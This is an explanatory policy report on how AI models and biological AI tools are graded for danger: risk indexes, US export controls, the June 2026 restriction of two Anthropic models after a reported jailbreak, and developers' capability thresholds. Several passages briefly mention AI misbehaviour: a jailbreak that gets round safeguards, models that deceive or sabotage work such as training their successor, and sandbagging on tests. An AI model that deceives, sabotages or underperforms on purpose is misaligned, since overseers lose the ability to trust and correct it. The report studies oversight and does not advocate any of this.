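RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have graded finished tools instead of data. Their Global Risk Index covers specialised AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins or predict how a mutation will change a virus. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) defines eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. The researchers found 1,131 tools,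 890 of them in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches. They judged that 367 of these might have frontier capabilities, and chose 57 for detailed assessment.

Each of the 57 tools received a composite score based on its *misuse-relevant capabilities* (what it could do to help someone cause harm) and its maturity and availability (roughly how ready it was for use and how easily people could get it). RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools Red, which indicates high concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

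According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 61.5% of the top-risk tools were fully open source, which is eight of the 13. The report also cites a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. These findings are worrying, but the 61.5% partly reflects the scoring method. A tool that anyone can download scores higher for availability, so open tools were more likely to be rated Red. Chan and colleagues report a more informative result from the same analysis, which found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's capabilities were and how accessible it was. Developers do not seem to have held back the more dangerous tools, although a sample of 57 could easily miss a weak tendency to do so.

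The index includes availability, so it measures something closer to risk than to hazard. A Red tool might have been rated Amber, with the same abilities, if its developer had kept it private. Including availability makes sense for a government deciding which tools to investigate first, but the rating would work less well as a label on a file.

The public cannot look up a tool's colour because the index does not disclose which finalist tools it assessed, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. Secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the most dangerous free tools could help people who want to misuse them. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores and leaves a university choosing software without a warning. Chemical hazards can be labelled openly because knowing that a bottle contains poison rarely gives much help to someone who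 wants to misuse it.

Zakaria also warns that fixed categories miss risks at their boundaries, such as when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose AI model that can plan the work. Chan and colleagues make the same point about their own risk tiers. They rate AI protein design as a moderate risk by itself, but a higher one if the user can also order synthetic DNA or let the system run experiments on its own. WHO objected to fixed biosafety levels for a very similar reason.

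The index also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore building a successor that will search for new tools and update its assessments continuously, with summaries for the public and details for trusted governments. It will include a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools, though RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate.

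### Agent summary statements as a pattern for AI

Besides the four levels, the American biosafety manual contains *agent summary statements*, short entries on individual pathogens, and AI developers could copy this feature too. An entry typically covers past infections in laboratories, how the pathogen spreads, and which precautions suit which activities. Organisms are grouped where possible. In CDC's *Agent Summary Statements*, an archived set from an earlier edition, all the varieties of one *Leptospira* species share an entry, but the *Salmonella* that causes typhoid has an entry separate from the other salmonellas.

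A statement of this kind for an AI model could describe the harmful tasks the model can help with, any known incidents, and the safeguards needed for each use. It would list running the model behind filters, connecting it to laboratory equipment and publishing its weights separately, just as the tuberculosis statement separates handling a sample from growing a culture. A compressed copy might share the original's statement, while a version retrained on virus data would need a new one. Developers could build on the *model cards* they already publish, which describe a model's tests and intended uses. A start-up that downloaded the model would learn much more from such a statement than from a single number.

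Pathogens are easier to write about, however. Over 200 experts contributed to the current American manual, with decades of laboratory accidents to learn from. A model card usually comes from the company that made the model, which has an obvious interest in how dangerous the model looks. Pathogens also change slowly enough for printed guidance to stay useful. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) compares the 2020 edition with the previous one, which was 11 years older. AI models change much faster, so a statement about one would need a date, the exact version it covers, and someone responsible for updating it.

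## What happened when governments tried to list AI models?

An export-control list determines who may receive something dangerous, while safety data sheets and biosafety levels are for people who already have it. The United States has used export controls on AI models through a list entry that it never enforced and a letter that took two models offline worldwide. Outside export law, it has also created a category for powerful models, with a secret criterion for inclusion.

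### How an export-control list works

The Commerce Department keeps the main American list, the Commerce Control List, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) explains that the department can require a licence to export a listed item, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country.

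Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Advanced AI chips, for example, are classified under 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical equipment, and the remaining digits identify the entry. An E in place of the A would mean *technology*, which in export law is the information needed to develop, make or use something.

An entry usually sets technical parameters, such as a chip's processing performance. The exporter checks the item against them and then looks up the destination. The regulations sort countries into groups. Country Group D:5, for instance, contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Depending on the item, the country and the customer, the exporter may need no licence, qualify for a standing exception, or have to apply for a licence. For some combinations, BIS announces beforehand that it will presume approval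 or denial.

An ECCN is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an item is to hold. An AI chip is safer to handle than a bottle of bleach, but it is on the list because of what a foreign army might compute with it. The list doesn't restrict how an American company stores its chips within the United States.

Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague, the company has, in legal terms, exported it to India. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States.

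### The rise and fall of ECCN 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put model weights on the list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091, a technology entry in the computer category. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is about 16 times the training compute of the 70-billion-weight model described earlier. BIS used compute as a proxy for what a model could do.

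BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. It also thought that every copy stored abroad increased the risk of theft, even in an allied country with good export controls. The entry therefore required a licence for every destination. According to an article in National Law Review, BIS would presume approval for a list of close allies and denial for everyone else. Permanent regular employees of companies based in those allied countries could work with the weights without a deemed-export licence.

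The entry could also cover weights trained abroad on controlled chips. A company in Paris that trained a very large closed model on such chips might have needed an American licence to send the weights to Brazil.

Unusually for an export control, 4E091 came with storage rules. Companies based in allied countries could use an exception instead of applying for a licence, but only if they kept the weights in a sufficiently secure facility. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. The company also had to limit how fast information could leave through any connection to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface could use that connection. For a 140-gigabyte model, that threshold is about 9 kilobytes a second. An American developer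 that kept the same weights in the United States didn't have to follow these rules, because it wasn't exporting them.

The entry excluded published weights, and its threshold could rise. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models below that figure would have dropped off the list. This was sensible, since restricting a model achieves little when a rival can download a bigger one. Developers could classify their models themselves using government guidance, or ask BIS to do it.

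Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO found that the rule remained legally in effect, although many later accounts say that the government rescinded it at that point. Commerce had only begun to rescind it. For the next 18 months, the list contained a class for model weights that was not enforced.

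The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions removed, so the control list no longer has an entry for model weights.

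Nobody enforced the entry, so there is almost no evidence of how it would have worked. No exporter had to argue with BIS over whether the entry covered a model, and no attempted theft tested the storage rules.

### The Fable and Mythos directive

ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, but when the government hurriedly decided to restrict two of Anthropic's models that month, it instead used BIS's power to send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

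The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest and most powerful at the time. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found a *jailbreak* in Fable, a way around its safeguards that might help someone carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive told officials about it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said that the government already knew about these vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5,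 could also find them.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere, including in Anthropic's own offices. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. Companies and government agencies on an approved list could again use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The arrangement did not cover Fable 5. The public had to wait until both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the restriction began, as Conner (2026) recounts in *The Many Open Questions*.

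The letter wasn't a useful classification, because it named two products and gave no threshold by which other developers could judge their own models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it did not follow from formal testing or an agreed view of what makes a model too dangerous to release. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government also treated two models with similar abilities very differently. The Export Control Reform Act says that BIS's rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely", but the government sent this letter confidentially on a Friday evening.

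Some emergency power may still be necessary, since a government that discovers a serious danger after release can't wait months to add a new entry to a list. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. But he wanted independent assessment first, and protection against political favouritism.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

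When somebody in France asks Claude a question, the weights stay on a server, usually in the United States, and only text travels between the server and the user. Whether the government can treat this as an export depends on what it thinks it is controlling, and Rozenshtein sets out three possibilities.

| Controlled item | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who work directly with the files, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the files |
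| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who would receive those answers | The government has to connect the answers to something already on the control list |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Export rules have traditionally not covered foreign use of software hosted in the United States |

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, but a control on the weights alone would have left the public service running. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak.

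Commerce's letter went much further, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the regulations allow this. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable sees none of its weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that having theoretical access to a technology is not the same as receiving it, and that even seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

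The government's best reply is probably to point to *distillation*, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. If training on enough of a model's answers can reproduce much of its ability, then access to the answers may be almost as good as access to the weights. This argument is awkward for Anthropic, which has often complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models this way.

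The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a computer turns it into *object code*, which it can run. With enough effort, an engineer can recover something like the source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code from what counts as a release. The essay argues that a chatbot's answer likewise shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

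This comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing a large program. But distillation takes many questions, so it could justify limits on bulk use far more easily than a ban on a French student asking one question. The reported reason for the letter was also a jailbreak, which had little to do with distillation.

The government could also avoid the problem of release by arguing that some of Fable's answers are themselves technology. Export law counts information needed to develop or use a controlled item as technology. If Fable wrote instructions for building controlled hacking software, those instructions might qualify, and Anthropic would certainly have released them to the user. This argument seems right for some answers, but the letter didn't identify any such answers or the controlled items they would help with, and most of what people ask a chatbot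 has nothing to do with controlled items.

Commerce also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the requirement to all foreign nationals. It cited a power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies as well, but that doesn't settle whether using a technology remotely means receiving it.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover remote use. The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule also suggests this, because its conditions for approved foreign data centres did not prohibit them from offering access to models through an API. The rule is weaker evidence, since those conditions did not define "export".

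The critics seem to have the better case on the text of the regulations. Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, but the models were available again about a week later, and the government never conceded the point. Lutnick's letter of 26 June told Anthropic that a licence would "no longer be required" for the approved organisations, including for deemed exports. He evidently thought everyone else still needed one.

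### Published weights and the remaining chokepoints

The legal dispute concerns closed models. Open-weight models are exempt because the export regulations don't apply to published technology or software. The exemption partly reflects American free speech protections. It is also practical, because a licence depends on knowing who will receive something, and nobody can check who receives a file that anyone can download.

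ECCN 4E091 expressly protected the intentional publication of model weights. A developer would probably have failed to get a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, which was not among the favoured allies, but it could lawfully have posted the same weights on the internet for anyone in Brazil or elsewhere to download.

Exempting published weights would be absurd in a hazard classification, since publication doesn't change what the weights can do and makes them much easier to misuse. The exemption makes more sense in an export control, which regulates transfers to particular people. Anyone who bases hazard classes on an export-control list will have to deal with this difference, because an item's absence from the list doesn't mean that it is safe.

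Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce these risks if applied at the right chokepoints. One is the period before publication, when only the developer has copies of the weights. Another is hardware, because training a large model or running it for many users takes a lot of chips.

The November 2026 rule concentrates on hardware. China's companies already faced restrictions on buying advanced American chips, but they could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop this workaround. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies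 based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure of how much arithmetic the chips can do, which is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres linked together count as one, and those that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

This rule works differently from the Anthropic letter. Its licence requirement applies to the physical chips and to what their owner does with them, which gives the rule a much stronger legal basis. It does not treat renting a chip over the internet as an export. A similar rule for models could restrict who may receive the weights and what services they may run with them, but it wouldn't help if the weights never left America.

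Hardware controls also work better against large projects than small ones. A Chinese laboratory needs thousands of chips to train a leading model, but a criminal group can run a compressed 35-gigabyte copy of a published model on a single chip, which it can rent almost anywhere.

### Covered frontier models

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that created another kind of class for AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for a model's cyber abilities. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides which models qualify after consulting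 other officials.

The consequences are formally voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer can choose those partners together. The order also rules out using these provisions to require a licence for new models.

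The order is limited as a hazard classification because it covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not qualify. Participation is also voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that important models could escape review if their developers choose not to take part. It also notes that the order leaves the definition of "covered frontier model" to the agencies.

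The White House finished the resulting framework in August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, although the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In mid-October, Conner found that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had been allowed to read it. Public information therefore doesn't show how many models, if any, the NSA director has designated since August.

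The clearest public example of government influence over a release came before the framework was finished. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, saying that the government had asked it to. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", and that the administration cleared the company for a broad launch on 8 July.

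The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, because any developer thinking of refusing has seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, although OpenAI might also have agreed to keep good relations or because it shared the concern. An article in Just Security argues that a compulsory permit system would need authority under an existing law or a new one from Congress. By requesting cooperation while keeping export controls available, the government can get much the same result without having to show a court that it has the power to require permits.

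### Should the criterion be secret?

Secrecy has advantages. A developer that knew the exact tasks in the NSA's benchmark could train its model on them, or train it to fail them, and the result would be a poor measure of what the model could do elsewhere. The tasks might also show attackers which weaknesses in American systems worry the NSA most. Even a list of designated models could help criminals decide which one to steal. RAND withheld the names of the biological tools in its index, and there is a similar case for secrecy here.

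But a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't prepare for it. Under ECCN 4E091, a company could calculate before training whether its model would exceed 10²⁶ operations. A company that expects to meet the NSA's threshold has to guess what it is, or ask officials and trust their answer. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but small companies and foreign developers may find this much harder to arrange than OpenAI does.

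Secrecy also makes a classification hard to contest. In the titanium dioxide case, manufacturers could read the committee's reasoning and find the mistake about density, though they took years to win. A developer can't easily do that with a classified test. People outside the government also can't check whether it applies the same threshold to a company it likes and a company it is fighting in court. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly approving one political party as a trusted partner and refusing the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public can't rule it out when the system is secret.

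A public criterion based on a number such as training compute can also miss improvements made after the main training. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that a published number and a classified assessment should both serve only as a first screen. It recommends that officials then test for dangerous abilities, watch for later changes to the model, and consider how the developer plans to release it.

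The criterion can be partly public and partly secret, and much of this disagreement comes from overlooking that. Examination boards publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the appeals procedure, and keep only the questions secret until the day of the exam. The NSA could similarly publish the kinds of cyber task it tests, the level of success that makes a model a covered frontier model, and the consequences of that designation, while keeping the tasks themselves classified. Some information would still leak, because a developer that submits one model after another will gradually learn what scores well on the test. The NSA would therefore have to keep writing new tasks, which is expensive, but a fully secret benchmark would require the same work.

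## How do AI developers grade their own models?

The NSA's threshold is secret, but the leading AI developers publish theirs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each have a document that describes dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards a model at each level should have. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since revised their documents, but they have never used a common scale.

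They do share a structure, which Anthropic (2026) calls an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a capability threshold, then the company introduces stricter safeguards. This lets a company plan for dangers that don't exist yet. Suppose the threshold is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The company runs an *evaluation*, a set of tests meant to show whether a new model can do this. If the model can, the company protects the weights better against theft and adds *classifiers*, AI models that read prompts and answers and block dangerous ones.

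### Three sets of thresholds

The table summarises the latest versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026). A *zero-day exploit* is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
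|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (and chemistry) | First threshold: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Second: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | High: gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one through connected equipment without human help | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
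| Cyber | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: develops working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
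| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or automates the work of any Google team that improves AI |

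OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels in each domain. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, because it could do damage inside the company or be stolen before launch.

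Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *Critical Capability Levels*. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes these as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company added *Tracked Capability Levels* in some domains to catch less extreme dangers sooner. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons against both kinds of level.

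OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber is closer to hazard, while Google's cyber threshold is closer to risk. OpenAI's describes an ability, which a tester could in principle check by giving the model some well-defended systems and seeing whether it breaks in unaided, although people would argue about what counts as "many" systems. Google's threshold describes an outcome, and the harm to expect from a model depends on what it can do, how many attackers would use it and how quickly defenders patch their software. If defences improved enough, a model could drop below Google's threshold without any change to its weights.

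The difference is smaller than the wording suggests, because Google starts from the possible harm. The previous version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. It also sets the levels as if there were no mitigations, so Google's own filters cannot lower a model's grade.

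One of Anthropic's thresholds explicitly depends on how people use a model. It covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive people. A company could quickly push a model over this threshold by giving it access to computers that hold sensitive assets. The worry is that a system over the threshold could sabotage work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by interfering with the training of its successor.

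The thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023. A fixed baseline is useful because each new model would otherwise look harmless next to the slightly weaker one before it. But two companies with different baselines can disagree about a model even with identical test results.

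### Domains that are missing

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, meaning no level of hacking ability at which the company promises to do more. Yet the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of their cyber abilities. Anthropic does test for such abilities, and it says the policy doesn't cover every risk it considers important.

Developers also differ in how they treat nuclear and radiological weapons. Google groups them with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological dangers among the areas it is still researching, along with *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance on tests) and autonomous replication.

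In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, choosing to handle it through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in ways expected to cause severe harm. Each choice is defensible, since persuasion is hard to measure but could do a lot of damage. However, a model that was very good at manipulation but had no other dangerous ability would reach a critical level under Google DeepMind's framework but not OpenAI's.

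### The history of AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are the best-known attempt to rate whole models on a single numbered scale. The changelog of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* records how the company gradually gave up the single scale.

In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, an AI Safety Level (ASL) referred both to a kind of model and to the safeguards it needed, so there could be an "ASL-3 model" and "ASL-3 security". This is like using one number for a pathogen's risk group and for the laboratory where people handle it. Anthropic separated the two in October 2024 because it wanted to apply safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model. Since then, an ASL has referred only to a group of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determine when a model needs them.

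Anthropic also loosened its rules for testing in 2024. The first policy prescribed details such as using 1% of compute for elicitation. It also set a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic (2026) admits in a log of policy updates that it didn't follow every detail. One round of tests was three days late. More seriously, some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, and its methods couldn't measure that margin with confidence.

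Under the new rules, elicitation was supposed to match the effort a real adversary might make. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This was probably better science, but it made the grading harder to check, because outsiders can more easily see whether a company ran a named test than whether its argument is good enough.

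In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. It also dropped its promise to define the tests for each ASL by the time it had a model at the level below because, it said, thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can know a great deal about viruses and still be a poor research engineer, so a single number for the whole model would overstate one danger or understate the other. The chemical system avoids this by giving a substance a separate category for each kind of hazard.

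Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers for prompts and answers, exemptions for trusted users with a legitimate need, and rewards for outsiders who found jailbreaks. Earlier that month, on 14 May, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This argument is reasonable, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it came into force.

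The third version, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic still uses the term ASL for safeguards already in place. But for future models, it now considers a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and instead describes what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. WHO gave up its numbered laboratory levels in 2020 for similar reasons.

The arguments appear in *risk reports*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an argument about sabotage by misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer doesn't want. It has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also has a section on what could be wrong with the assessment and a review by Claude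 itself. A specialist will learn far more from this than from "ASL-3", but a hospital that wants to know whether a model is safe to install will struggle to use it.

### The zone of ambiguity

The if-then structure needs a test that shows when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic expected the evidence to be fairly clear but found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic's main example is biology. By February 2026, its models passed most of the biological tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the danger was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the danger is high either, because a model can answer difficult questions about viruses without being much use to someone trying to grow one. The quick tests are useful for screening, since a model that fails them without deliberately underperforming is probably not dangerous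 in this way. A model that passes might offer only textbook knowledge, or it might give real help to someone trying to do harm.

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work instead of answering questions on a screen. The results were still ambiguous. Such trials also have a problem that toxicology studies don't, because they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

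Anthropic responded to the uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards. The stand-in values for poorly known chemical ingredients are also cautious, but they give the supplier a reason to find out the real value. An AI developer has less reason to resolve the uncertainty about a model if a newer one will have replaced it by the time the answer is known.

Applying ASL-3 as a precaution worked well enough inside Anthropic, which says it could implement the standard at a reasonable cost. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too, but saying it could not rule out that a model had crossed one was a weak argument.

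OpenAI reached the same position with cyber abilities. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI had drawn this conclusion about Astra the day before, based on expert judgement and evaluations over the preceding few days.

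OpenAI then paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It isolated the places where it tested the model, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption and protection of the weights. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training, with a system that reads the model's written reasoning and alerts security staff. More than a year earlier, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, had complained that the company hadn't worked out what it would do at the Critical level. The August measures were substantial, but OpenAI had to scale up some of them after the model existed, which if-then commitments are supposed to prevent.

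### A threshold crossed by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has been even harder to apply, because one way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed. In the policy's example, a developer normally trains with three times as much compute each year and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together these have the effect of a ninefold increase in compute. Two normal years would therefore produce an 81-fold increase. To double its rate of progress, the developer would have to achieve that in one year.

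The doubling must also be plausibly due in large part to automated research, not just to more staff or chips. Anthropic has rewritten this threshold twice in 2026. In April it clarified that it meant a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity, because twice as much work may produce much less than twice as much progress. In July it excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

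In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in that version. The measurements are too uncertain to establish from this result that the true value is below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

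Around the same time, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year. For its similar-sounding threshold, Anthropic instead compares the current pace with the fastest pace it sustained, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.

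In a securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had seen in current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. A company also has good reason to count expectations, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind that progress is finished. If the company waits for proof, it will strengthen its safeguards too late. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts it relies on, and METR was not allowed to share some of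 them.

Anthropic has crossed a threshold that none of its current models is known to have crossed, which also complicates classifying models. Its policy requires an external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses that threshold. It isn't obvious which model now meets this definition. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

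### Did Anthropic weaken its commitments?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. The company says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Critics can cite this change as evidence that Anthropic made strict promises when dangerous models were far away and relaxed them once keeping them became burdensome.

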